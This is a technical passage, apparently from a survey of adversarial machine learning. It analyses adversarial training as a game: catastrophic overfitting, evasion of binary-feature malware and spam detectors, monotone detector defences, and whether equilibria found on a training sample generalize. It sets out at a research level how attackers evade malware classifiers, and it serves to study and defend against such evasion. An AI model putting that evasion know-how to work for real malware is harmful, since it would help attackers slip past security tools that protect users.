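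A different surrogate can also align the two goals while both players keep the same loss. For two labels, *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (2022) proves that the ramp and sigmoid losses, which level off for badly misclassified points, are consistent under attack, meaning that classifiers that approach the lowest possible surrogate loss also approach the lowest possible error rate. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) considers an adversary who moves first and a class of losses shaped like the error count. An attack is optimal for such a loss exactly when it is optimal for the error count. Both results assume the learner can choose any classifier, so they don't cover a network with a fixed architecture.

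### Catastrophic overfitting

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, replaces PGD's many steps with one:

a = ε · sign(∇ₐL(w, x, y)).

In the FastAT benchmark, training with FGSM on CIFAR-10 took about 2,000 seconds, compared with 7,000 for PGD. If ε is so small that the loss is nearly linear within the allowed set, FGSM's single step is close to a best response. With larger ε, a network can suddenly lose all its robustness to stronger attacks while it continues to resist FGSM. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

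In one run reported by Cevher et al., the final network correctly classified 94.2% of images altered by FGSM, 1.5% of those altered by 10-step PGD, and none of those altered by AutoPGD. An adversary could therefore lower the network's accuracy by about 94 percentage points by switching from FGSM to AutoPGD.

In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's weights every 100 batches to examine the collapse. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 when they agree, fell from 0.82 to 0, so FGSM no longer pointed towards damaging perturbations.

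Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their running average, which was still robust, to the collapsed network, and ran a new FGSM attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along the whole line, but the network lost about 70% of its robustness. Because the loss under FGSM hardly changes while φ rises steeply, gradient steps on the training loss barely push the weights back. Three-step PGD, a slightly better attack, doesn't reveal the problem either, since the collapsed network's accuracy under it was 86%.

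According to Pan, FGSM becomes harmless, so the network in effect trains on unaltered images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) instead compares the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, a pattern that the network learns to recognize. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label. The run that ended at 94.2% fits the trigger explanation better, because the same network was only 75.4% accurate on unaltered images. If FGSM were just harmless, the two figures would be about equal.

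*SORA* (2026) groups the existing remedies into random starting points, adaptive step sizes and regularization. These don't always work. In the FastAT benchmark, three runs of ELLE, which encourages the loss to be locally linear, averaged 32.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce these figures. By the same calculation, the failed run would still have scored about 37% under 50-step PGD.

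Pan's remedy is to test the network with 10-step PGD after every pass through the data and reset the weights to their running average if robustness has dropped. He added this to a one-step method that had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With the resets, no run collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.5%, the same as for PGD training with averaged weights. The resets don't work for plain FGSM training, because the averaged weights eventually drift too.

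### Large step sizes

Even with an exact attack, the learner's step size affects where training goes. As in the earlier one-message example, the logistic loss has no minimizer if a linear classifier can separate the data under attack. Feng and Paudice prove that, for any constant step size, the direction of the weights still converges to the robust max-margin direction, which keeps the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest point the adversary can produce. Ordinary training converges to the direction that maximizes this distance for the unaltered data.

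Convergence is very slow. After t steps, the error in the direction is at most of order ln ln t / ln t, and it reaches that order on one dataset with two points. This ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps and still about 0.12 after a trillion.

The loss can keep rising during training for much the same reason that weights flip in Balcan and colleagues' game. Feng and Paudice's example has one large feature and a huge number of tiny ones. The tiny features are smaller than the adversary's limit c, so their best weight is zero, but steps of a constant size η keep carrying the weights past zero. If the steps are large, the large feature adds at most 4ηT to the margin in T steps, while the tiny ones together subtract at least ηcT²/2. With T = 1,000 and c = 0.5, the large feature adds at most 4,000η and the tiny ones subtract at least 250,000η. But the example then needs 16 trillion tiny features,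 so it is weak evidence about ordinary datasets.

For neural networks, Feng and Paudice measured sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in w with the altered images held fixed. When ordinary training uses the whole dataset for each step, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. Under adversarial training of four architectures on CIFAR-10, it also rose at first, but then drifted downward as it oscillated. Small random changes to the training data didn't have the same effect, so the adversary's choice of changes seems to matter.

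A decline in sharpness suggests that training moves towards flatter regions of the loss, but it doesn't show that φ has a minimum there, because the calculation leaves out the adversary's response. In the 2024 measurements mentioned earlier, the top eigenvalues were larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training, so the comparison probably depends on the training method.

### Which claim fits which setting

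The evidence that adversarial training reaches a Nash equilibrium is limited to special cases. Small steps on φ lead to one in Balcan and colleagues' linear game. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove convergence for two players with very wide networks, but not for an adversary who changes a classifier's inputs. For language models, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) derives a unique Nash equilibrium between an attacker that writes prompts and a defender that answers them. The proof covers only tabular policies, which have a separate adjustable probability for every possible text, but the training adjusts network weights.

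For image classifiers trained with multi-step attacks, a Stackelberg equilibrium better describes what training aims for. The adversary's part of the equilibrium condition is roughly met, since the training attacks come within a few points of the strongest known attacks. To test whether the weights are even locally optimal, researchers would have to change them slightly in many directions, run a new attack on each changed network, and check that the robust loss never falls.

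With one-step attacks, the evidence supports only the weakest claim, that training finds weights at which the loss under the attack used in training is low and nearly stationary. After catastrophic overfitting, a network with such weights can misclassify almost every image under a 10-step attack.

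## Adversaries who choose among discrete edits

Malware detectors and text filters often use features that are either present or absent, so an evader chooses from a finite list of edits instead of a continuous range. Such a game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies, though it has one in mixed strategies under mild conditions. Even then, finding the evader's best response requires a combinatorial search. If the evader can only add features, the learner can avoid this search by using a detector whose score never falls when a program gains a feature.

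### Features that are present or absent

In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) represent each Windows program as a vector with one entry for each of 22,761 system functions, set to 1 if the program calls the function and 0 if not. Text filters often encode words in the same way, or count how often each one occurs.

Al-Dujaili and colleagues let the adversary add function calls but not remove them, since removing one may stop the malware from working. With three features, the program (1, 0, 0) can stay as it is or become (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) or (1, 1, 1). A program that calls 100 of the 22,761 functions can end up with any of 2²²⁶⁶¹ feature lists, a number with more than 6,800 digits.

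An adversary with many available edits may still have none that works. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that the versions of a program that both function and evade a given detector form a tightly constrained set, which may be empty.

### A game with two features

Suppose a malicious program must leave a trace in one of two features, and the detector can check only one. The learner's loss is 1 if the program goes undetected.

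| | Trace in feature 1 | Trace in feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Check feature 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Check feature 2 | 1 | 0 |

There is no pure equilibrium, because the evader wants to move the trace whenever the detector finds it, and the learner wants to check the other feature whenever the detector misses it. If each player flips a coin to choose, the program gets through half the time and neither can do better, so the value is ½. Randomizing helps only because the learner can't use a detector that checks both features, which would catch every program.

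A mixed equilibrium can exist even if the learner chooses from infinitely many networks, as long as the evader has a finite number K of edits. Each network has K losses, one for each edit, and the expected loss is linear in both players' probabilities. Sion's theorem requires only one player's set to be compact, and the evader's set of probabilities is compact. If the loss is never negative, the duality gap is therefore zero and the evader has an optimal mixture. The learner also has an optimal mixture if its set of weights is compact and the loss is continuous in the weights, a case Glicksberg's theorem also covers.

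With unbounded weights and a logistic loss, the learner may be able to approach the best value but not reach it. If the loss counts errors, the learner can always reach it, because a network can be right or wrong on the K edited versions in at most 2ᴷ ways. The learner in effect chooses from a finite list, so an exact mixed equilibrium exists for any set of networks.

The learner never needs to mix more than K networks, and it needs far fewer for an approximate equilibrium. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) uses a bound on this number that grows only with the logarithm of the number of pure strategies. If the learner draws k networks from its optimal mixture and uses them equally often, and losses lie between 0 and 1, the chance that their average loss against a given edit exceeds the mixture's expected loss by more than δ is at most e^(−2kδ²). With 2¹⁰⁰ possible edits and δ = 0.1,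 about 3,500 networks are enough.

### Searching for the best edit

Against a linear detector, an evader who can add features without effort adds every feature with a negative weight. The problem becomes hard when edits require different amounts of effort. Suppose a message's score has to fall by 6 points to get through. One edit removes 5 points for 4 units of effort, and two others each remove 3 points for 3 units. A greedy evader starts with the first edit, which removes the most points per unit of effort, but then needs a second edit, for a total of 7 units. The two smaller edits together would have removed the 6 points for 6 units. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, cite a proof that evading even a linear classifier is NP-hard when the features are binary, although good approximations exist.

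In a network, edits can also interact. Let the malware score be

1 − max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are 1 if the evader makes the first or second addition and 0 otherwise. Either addition alone leaves the score at 1, but the two together cut it to 0. A greedy search that tries one change at a time finds no gain and stops. With 22,661 possible additions, there are about 257 million pairs to try.

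Exact methods exist for some models. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) expresses the search as a mixed-integer linear program, in which the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. This works because each unit in these networks has only two possible outputs. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) instead searches a graph in which each step is an edit. The problem remains hard in the worst case with either method.

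### Games too large to write down

The players can sometimes solve a huge game by solving a series of small ones. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) describes the double oracle method, which dates from 2003. The method starts with a few strategies for each player and finds a mixed equilibrium of that small game. Each player then searches the full game for a best response to the other's mixture and adds it to the small game. The process repeats until neither player finds an improvement.

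Suppose the evader in the two-feature game can also add any of 100 features that the detector ignores, which gives it 2 · 2¹⁰⁰ actions. The method might start with "check feature 1" and "trace in feature 1". The evader responds with "trace in feature 2", the learner responds with "check feature 2", and the small game now matches the table above. Neither player can improve on the coin flips, so the method stops with two strategies for each player.

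The two best responses also give the exploitability of the current mixtures. In a finite game the method always reaches an equilibrium, but it may have to add nearly every strategy first.

With neural networks, each best response for the learner requires a training run, and neither player can be sure of finding an exact one. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) proves that a version with approximate responses reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability, but in practice it caps the number of rounds. In *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), only the adversary has a finite list to mix over, and the other player needs only an approximate best response in each round. *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for some games with high-dimensional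 action sets, but the algorithm requires payoffs with a low-dimensional structure and a solver for the ordinary training problem.

When the learner moves first, only the evader's list of edits needs to grow. Li and Vorobeychik (2018) study a Stackelberg game in which the evader weighs its chance of getting through against the penalty for its edits. For linear classifiers, they use a mixed-integer program to find the best model against a short list of edits. They then add the evader's best response to that model to the list and run the program again. Their paper *Scalable Optimization of Randomized Operational Decisions in Adversarial Classification Settings* uses a similar procedure to choose randomized decisions.

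For other models, including neural networks, Li and Vorobeychik propose repeated retraining. The learner attacks its current model, adds the altered messages to the training data, and retrains, keeping the altered messages from earlier rounds. Alternating best responses in the two-feature game would cycle, but retraining stops once the data contain both versions of the program. At that point the data include the evader's best response to the current model, so the training loss is an upper bound on the loss under attack. The bound may be loose, because the training loss also counts old edits that the evader would no longer choose.

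In their experiments, retraining did nearly as well as the exact method and could handle much larger problems. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification* (2016) tested retraining on emails described by 2,000 binary word features. All four types of classifier became more robust, but a three-layer network remained easier to evade than the others.

Removing features to simplify a model can make it easier to evade. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, an earlier paper by Li and Vorobeychik, considers senders who replace words with synonyms. If a filter keeps only one of two similar words as a feature, the sender can switch to the other.

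### Half an edit

To make gradient methods usable again, researchers often let each feature take any value from 0 to 1. A network's loss generally isn't linear in the edits, so a value of ½ usually doesn't represent a coin flip between making an edit and not making it. It does so only if the loss is linear in the edits, which makes the loss at ½ the average of the losses at 0 and 1. If independent coin flips decide several edits, the loss only needs to be linear in each one separately.

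Suppose a small ReLU network gives a program the score

max(0, x₁ − ½) + max(0, x₂ − ½),

where x₁ and x₂ are 1 if the program leaves a trace in that feature, and the detector raises an alarm above ¼. Every real malicious program leaves one trace, scores ½ and sets off the alarm, so a coin flip between the two traces never helps the evader. Half a trace in each feature scores 0 and gets through, but no such program exists.

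The relaxed set contains all the real edits, so the relaxation can raise the robust loss but never lower it. This makes the learner more defensive, as Brückner and colleagues expected, and here it would lead the learner to reject a perfect detector. The relaxation leaves the robust loss unchanged if the loss is convex in the edits, as logistic loss with a linear score is, and the evader can make each edit independently. A convex function on a box is largest at a corner, and every corner is then a real edit. Even then, half an edit may do less damage than making the full edit with probability one half, so the relaxed game can still lack a pure Nash equilibrium.

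An attack on the relaxed features has to finish by rounding them to 0 or 1, which can make the attack fail. The usual methods either round up from 0.5 or round at random, so that 0.7 becomes 1 with a probability of 70%. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, compared both with a new, more careful method on Android malware. One attack on an ordinary network succeeded 49% of the time with the better of the usual methods and 100% with the new one. On an adversarially trained network, its success rates were 26% and 68%. Tests that used the usual methods had therefore overstated detectors' robustness.

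### Adversarial training with rounded attacks

In 2018, Al-Dujaili and colleagues adapted Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training to binary features. Their main attacks took 50 gradient steps with feature values allowed to vary between 0 and 1, then rounded the result. Another attack changed one feature at a time, choosing the one with the steepest slope. The learner trained on altered malware and unaltered harmless programs, since developers of harmless software have no reason to evade the detector. Al-Dujaili and colleagues justified the learner's step by citing Danskin's theorem, which doesn't guarantee progress when several edits tie for worst.

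The table gives the percentage of malicious programs that evaded detection. The last column is for a separate attack method by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, which none of these networks was trained against.

| Attack used in training | No edits | Random rounding | One feature at a time | Grosse's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| Fixed rounding | 6.4 | 21.1 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
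| Random rounding | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| One feature at a time | 7.6 | 99.5 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

The network trained against the one-feature attack resisted that attack but almost no others, a problem that one-step training can also cause with images. Random rounding worked best, perhaps because it exposed the network to about four times as many distinct malicious feature lists as ordinary training did. Random rounding also raised the share of harmless programs flagged as malicious from 8.2% to 11.8%.

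Later attacks were much stronger. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested an Android detector trained with random rounding, and their attack succeeded 99.5% of the time when it could change any number of features. Another defence had kept its accuracy above 83% against 15 earlier attacks, but the new attack succeeded against it 95% of the time. With fewer than ten changes, the success rate was 36%. These attacks altered lists of features rather than working apps.

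### Detectors that additions cannot fool

A detector is monotone if adding features to a program never lowers its malware score. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020) gives the example of a linear model with no negative weights. If the detector is monotone, an evader who can only add features gains nothing by changing the program. The robust loss then equals the ordinary loss, so the learner can train on unaltered data without searching for attacks.

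If the evader can add any features without limit, a learner who moves first and can choose any detector loses nothing by choosing a monotone one. For any detector D, we can define a detector D′ that raises an alarm exactly when D does so for the program and every program that additions could produce from it. D′ is monotone because adding a feature can only shrink this set of programs. It catches exactly the malware that D catches under the worst attack, and it causes no false alarms that D doesn't. Computing D′ for a large network may be infeasible, so in practice the learner restricts the model to be monotone instead.

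Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that a monotone classifier is robust if the attacker's edits can't lower any of its features. They also state a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one on suitably processed features. Their definition of robustness concerns the final decision, so the score itself doesn't have to be monotone. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, an edit that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8 doesn't change the decision.

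Ordinary detectors fail against additions because harmless features can cancel malicious ones. If a malicious feature adds 3 to the score and each of four harmless additions subtracts 1, the total falls to −1. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) replace the sum with a maximum. A network converts each feature into a list of numbers, and the detector keeps the largest value in each position. Additions can't reduce these values, but they can raise them, which would lower the score wherever the last layer has a negative weight. The full design, MalSets, therefore allows only non-negative weights in that layer.

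They trained detectors on Android apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating the detectors every month. The attacks inserted code from harmless apps into malicious ones. In the last column, the strongest attack targeted every malicious app, and the detectors could learn from the altered apps.

| Detector | F-measure, no attack | Success of strongest attack | F-measure under attack |
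|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.375 | 100% | 0.174 |
| Same network, no negative weights | 0.131 | 0% | 0.131 |
| Maximum, unrestricted last layer | 0.481 | 96.5% | 0.367 |
| MalSets | 0.384 | 0% | 0.384 |

The difference between the last two rows matches the difference between Nash and Stackelberg play. If the evader adds nothing, the learner does better with the unrestricted detector, so MalSets and an inactive evader are not a Nash equilibrium when the learner can choose either detector. Once the evader responds, MalSets does slightly better than the unrestricted detector. Its advantage grows to 0.08 if the attacker also tries to keep altered apps out of the sample that analysts label.

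Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If a harmless app has all the features of a malicious one, the evader can add features until the two look identical, and any detector must then misclassify one of them. A monotone detector must score the harmless app at least as high as the malicious one. With a fixed list of 10,000 features, this problem affected 32% of the malware in Herzog and colleagues' data. The share fell to 3% when the detector could use every feature, including ones that first appeared after training.

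Monotonicity does not help if edits can lower the features. Many Windows detectors use the share of a file that each byte value makes up, and adding other bytes reduces that share. Gimenez and colleagues found that, with a standard feature set of this kind, a monotone network resisted attack for only 71.5% of the malware tested, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network.

Their method, ERDALT, first learns combinations of features whose values known attacks can't reduce. For example, an attacker may replace one function call with an equivalent one, which lowers one count and raises another but leaves their sum unchanged. ERDALT resisted attack for 96.0% of the malware. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random malicious program above a random harmless one, was 93.0%, compared with 91.6% for the ordinary network. A simpler approach, a random forest that used only features the known attacks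 never lowered, did better on both measures, with an AUC of 95.2% and no successful attacks. A new kind of edit could still defeat either method.

Herzog and colleagues describe attackers who remove malicious features without breaking the program as an open problem for their defence. In *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019), monotone classifiers had the strongest guarantees against insertions, but networks trained against both insertions and deletions were more robust when the attacker was not limited to insertions.

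### From a list of features to a working file

An evader who knows which features to change must still build a file with those changes. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list four constraints. The evader must have a way to make the edit, and the edited file must still do what it did before and look plausible to a human inspector. The edit must also survive automatic cleaning, such as the removal of unused code.

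Meeting these constraints usually changes other features too. For instance, new code may need supporting code, which the detector also records. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and compare them to the projection step in PGD. Side effects can raise or lower the malware score, and the attacker usually can't calculate them in advance. The learner doesn't need to calculate them if the detector is monotone and the side effects are also additions.

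Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real file can succeed only if some allowed change to its feature list would also succeed. The reverse isn't true, because there may be no working file with the required features. A test on feature lists can therefore overstate the danger. But if an exhaustive search of the allowed changes finds no evasion, real files are safe too.

Evasion is still practical under these constraints. Using 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically produced apps that evaded both a linear detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. The choice of features can matter more than the constraints. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) found that a PDF detector with numerical features was quite vulnerable to an attack that altered real files, while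 the same detector with yes-or-no features resisted that attack every time.

*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that current tools for altering Windows malware had limited success against more advanced detectors. Adding correctly labelled altered files to the training data reduced evasion further. But the tools were often unreliable, so a low evasion rate may be due as much to their failures as to the strength of the detectors.

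## Whether an equilibrium on the training sample holds for the data distribution

A learner trains on a sample but uses the model on new data. If every pair of strategies has nearly the same payoff on the sample as on the data distribution, an equilibrium on the sample is nearly an equilibrium on the distribution. Adversarial training of deep networks can violate this condition badly. For example, a network can resist attacks on almost all its training images but fail on half of the new ones. A learner who moves first needs only its robust loss to be similar on the sample and the distribution, and can check this on held-out images.

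### The empirical game and the population game

In the empirical game, the payoff f_S(w,a) is the average loss over the training sample S. In the population game, the payoff f_D(w,a) is the expected loss over the data distribution D. The robust losses φ_S(w) and φ_D(w) are the maxima of these payoffs over a. Three things may or may not carry over from the sample to the distribution:

- the value of the game, if the minimum of φ_S is close to the minimum of φ_D,
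- the learner's strategy, if a model that minimizes φ_S also comes close to minimizing φ_D,
- the equilibrium property, if two players who can't gain on the sample can't gain much on the distribution either.

A sample can give the right value for a game without giving the right equilibria, and vice versa. Suppose one spam filter has memorized the training messages and guesses on all other mail, while another filter is always right. Both have zero loss on the sample, and the game's value is zero on both the sample and the distribution, but a learner who picks the first filter misjudges half of the new mail. Now suppose some spam gets through whatever the players do, and this spam makes up 10% of all mail but, by chance, 20% of an otherwise representative sample. The sample then gives the wrong value but the right equilibria, because neither player can affect those messages.

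### A lemma for carrying equilibria over

Call a pair (w,a) a δ-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than δ by deviating alone. Suppose that f_S(w,a) and f_D(w,a) differ by at most α for every pair. Then every δ-equilibrium of the empirical game is a (δ + 2α)-equilibrium of the population game. If the learner switches from w to w′, its gain on the distribution is

f_D(w,a) − f_D(w′,a) ≤ (f_S(w,a) + α) − (f_S(w′,a) − α) ≤ δ + 2α.

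The same argument with the signs reversed covers the adversary.

In the earlier game with two spam filters, changing one entry from 50 to 15 made the link filter and disguised words a Nash equilibrium. Against that filter, 20% of the spam gets through if the sender disguises words and 15% if it hides links. Suppose these figures come from a sample and are off by up to 4 points. The true figures could then be 16% and 19%, so the sender would gain 3 points by switching to hidden links, which is within the lemma's bound of 8 points.

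For a finite number M of strategy pairs, with losses between 0 and 1, a standard inequality shows that the chance of any payoff being off by more than α on a sample of n messages is at most 2M·e^(−2nα²). For four pairs, 1,000 messages and α = 0.05, this bound is about 5%. A million pairs would need only about 3,500 messages for the same bound. A network has infinitely many possible weights, so the calculation has to use a measure of how flexible the set of models is instead of M.

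*Regression Equilibrium* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2019) studies a game in which this approach works. Several firms predict a value, such as the selling price of an apartment. Each user accepts any prediction within a personal tolerance of the true value and picks at random among the firms whose predictions are acceptable. A firm's payoff is its expected share of users.

Every empirical game of this kind has a pure Nash equilibrium because a single function of all the firms' models rises by exactly the amount any firm gains by switching models. If firms switch only when they gain at least some fixed amount, they must therefore eventually stop, and they stop at an approximate equilibrium. By the lemma, if the sample is large enough for α = ε/4, an ε/2-equilibrium on the sample is an ε-equilibrium on the distribution.

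Even when two firms each fit a straight line, the formula requires about 6.8 million examples to guarantee a 0.2-equilibrium with 95% probability, if the highest possible payoff is 1. The formula covers every distribution, so a typical distribution probably needs far fewer examples.

Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also give an example in which one firm's models are infinitely flexible and the other firms' best responses on the sample aren't best responses on the distribution. Half of the users need the prediction 0 and half need 1. Firms 2 and 3 can only predict 0 for everyone or 1 for everyone. Firm 1 uses a model that predicts 0 for every user in the sample and the correct answer for everybody else. If slightly more than half of the sample needs a 1, the best response for firms 2 and 3 on the sample is to predict 1. On the distribution, they then share half of the users with firm 1 and each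 get 1/6 of all users, but either of them could get 1/4 by switching to 0. Firm 1 itself isn't playing a best response on the sample. More data wouldn't help firms 2 and 3, because firm 1 can adapt its model to any finite sample.

### An adversary with no strategy for new images

In adversarial training, the adversary's action is a list of perturbations, one for each training image. The list has no entry for a new image, so the pair (w,a) isn't a pair of strategies in the population game. In that game, the adversary's strategy must be a rule that assigns a perturbation to every possible image and label.

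If every rule is allowed, α can stay large however big the sample is. For example, one rule attacks the training images and leaves all others unchanged. The network that collapsed under FGSM training classified 75.4% of unaltered images correctly but none of those altered by a strong attack. Against this rule, a network like it would have an error rate of about 100% on the sample and 25% on the distribution, so α would be at least about 0.75.

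A more natural set of rules consists of attacks computed from a network, such as "find the worst perturbation of this image for the weights w". The adversary can apply such a rule to new images, and it remains a best response to w because it finds the worst perturbation for each one. The adversary's half of the equilibrium condition therefore also holds on the data distribution, but whether the learner's half does still depends on α.

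For this set of rules, α is at least the difference between φ_S(w) and φ_D(w) for any network w. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a large network on CIFAR10. Under attack, it classified almost all of its training images correctly, but only 47% of the test images. Measured in error rates, α is therefore at least about 0.5. The lemma then guarantees only that a player can gain at most 1 by deviating, which is true of every pair of strategies. *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?* (2022) notes that bounds which cover all models at once can grow with the size of the training set.

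### Limiting the adversary

Restricting the adversary to a less flexible set of strategies makes α smaller. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) analyses this for image generators, where the adversary is a discriminator that applies one function to all images.

If the discriminator can be any function, the generator's loss measures a standard distance between the real and generated distributions, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A small distance from the training sample doesn't guarantee a small distance from the true distribution. A generator that memorizes the training images has zero divergence from the sample, but if the real data follow a high-dimensional Gaussian, its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true distribution is log 2, the largest possible value. Arora and colleagues show that this happens at any practical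 sample size.

If the discriminator is a network with p parameters, a sample of order p/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to bring the loss on the sample within ε of the loss on the data distribution for every generator. This is because such networks can represent only a limited number of noticeably different functions. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the sample needs about 100 million images, ignoring constants and logarithms.

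Limiting the discriminator's size weakens the guarantee. There can be two very different distributions that no discriminator within the limit can tell apart, so a generator can be near an equilibrium on the data distribution and still produce only a small part of the variety in the real data. Likewise, a classifier that is safe against a limited set of attack rules would have no guarantee against an attacker who uses a rule outside that set.

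### What a learner who moves first needs

A Stackelberg learner doesn't need the payoffs of all strategy pairs to carry over. Suppose only that φ_S and φ_D differ by at most β for every w. If ŵ minimizes φ_S and w\* minimizes φ_D, then

φ_D(ŵ) ≤ φ_S(ŵ) + β ≤ φ_S(w\*) + β ≤ φ_D(w\*) + 2β.

This argument doesn't use the adversary's training perturbations, so it doesn't matter that they can't be applied to new images. β is never larger than α and can be much smaller. For instance, the rule that attacks only training images makes α large but has no effect on β, because φ_D already uses the worst attack on every image.

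The learner can estimate its own network's error rate under a particular attack by running that attack on images it didn't use in training. With 10,000 such images, the estimate is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability, whatever the network's size. The learner can't tell from this test whether another network would have been better, or whether a stronger attack exists.

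Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, also define the generalization gap using only the robust loss, as φ_D(w) − φ_S(w). They prove that the expected gap is at most ε if the training algorithm is ε-stable, meaning that replacing one training example changes the trained model's loss by at most ε for every action of the adversary and every data point.

This is false for some games with a shared adversary. Let the data be 100 fair coin flips z, each 1 or −1, and let the loss be a(w + z) with a between −1 and 1. The learner sets w to minus the average flip, which makes φ_S zero. The true average flip is 0, so φ_D(w) = |w|, which is about 0.08 on average. But replacing one flip changes w, and therefore the loss, by at most 0.02. The definition of stability holds a fixed, while the a that maximizes the average loss can switch from −1 to 1 when w changes slightly.

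The bound does hold for adversarial training, at least if the training algorithm is deterministic. The adversary responds to each image separately, so φ is an average of worst-case losses. Replacing one example changes each of these losses by at most ε, so the standard argument for a single learner applies. For losses that are strongly concave in a, the worst action moves in proportion to w, so a bound of the same order also holds in games with a shared adversary.

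The stability approach relates generalization to how the players train. In convex-concave games, Farnia and Ozdaglar bound the generalization gap of gradient descent ascent by an expression with the factor (1 + η²ℓ²)^(T/2), where η is the step size, ℓ the smoothness of the loss and T the number of steps. With η = 0.1 and ℓ = 1, the factor is about 145 after 1,000 steps. The growth comes from the same outward spiral as in the game f = wa. Farnia and Ozdaglar also give an example where the gap grows this fast. A proximal method, which solves a small penalized game at each step, avoids this growth.

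For non-convex games, their upper bounds on generalization error are lower when the players update simultaneously at similar speeds than when an adversary fully optimizes at every step. Experiments with GANs showed the same pattern. But comparing two upper bounds can't prove that one method generalizes better. Adversarial training with PGD is also closer to the method with the higher bound, in which the adversary fully optimizes.

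### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training for longer makes a network worse on new data under adversarial training, which rarely happens in ordinary deep learning. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against 10-step PGD for 200 passes through the data. Its error rate on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at pass 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. The same happened on other image datasets.

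| Dataset | Lowest test error under attack (%) | Final test error under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 62.7 | 85.5 |

The error rate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the robust overfitting. Neither would a stronger attack on the training images, although it would have revealed catastrophic overfitting. Training with a one-step attack that avoided catastrophic overfitting still led to robust overfitting, and the error rate under attack rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

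In the game, later training moves the learner closer to a minimizer of φ_S and further from a minimizer of φ_D. The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was to stop early. When they held out 1,000 training images to decide when to stop, a smaller network had an error of 46.9%, close to its lowest error during training, 46.7%. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached an error of 42.3%, slightly lower than the 43.4% reported for TRADES, a more elaborate method, under the same attack.

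Penalties on large weights worked less well than early stopping. The best squared penalty still left a final error of 55.2%, so the strong regularizers that guarantee a unique equilibrium for linear models do not prevent overfitting here. Larger networks were more robust but also overfitted. Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. Adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier and stopping early cut the error to 40.2%.

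Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. In experiments by Robey, Cevher and colleagues, their margin-maximizing attack prevented most of the loss of robustness late in training. Averaging the weights in Pan and Yao's benchmark may also have helped partly by reducing overfitting.

Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that if the classes are well separated and the perturbations are small enough, infinitely many large networks have almost no error under attack on the training data and also do well on new data. The proof constructs these networks but doesn't show that gradient training would find them.

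### How many examples robustness takes

Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR10 may be too small for robust learning. They prove that robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1, and each input is a vector of d features with mean yθ and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The adversary can shift every feature by up to ε. The vector θ has length √d, and σ is of order d^(1/4).

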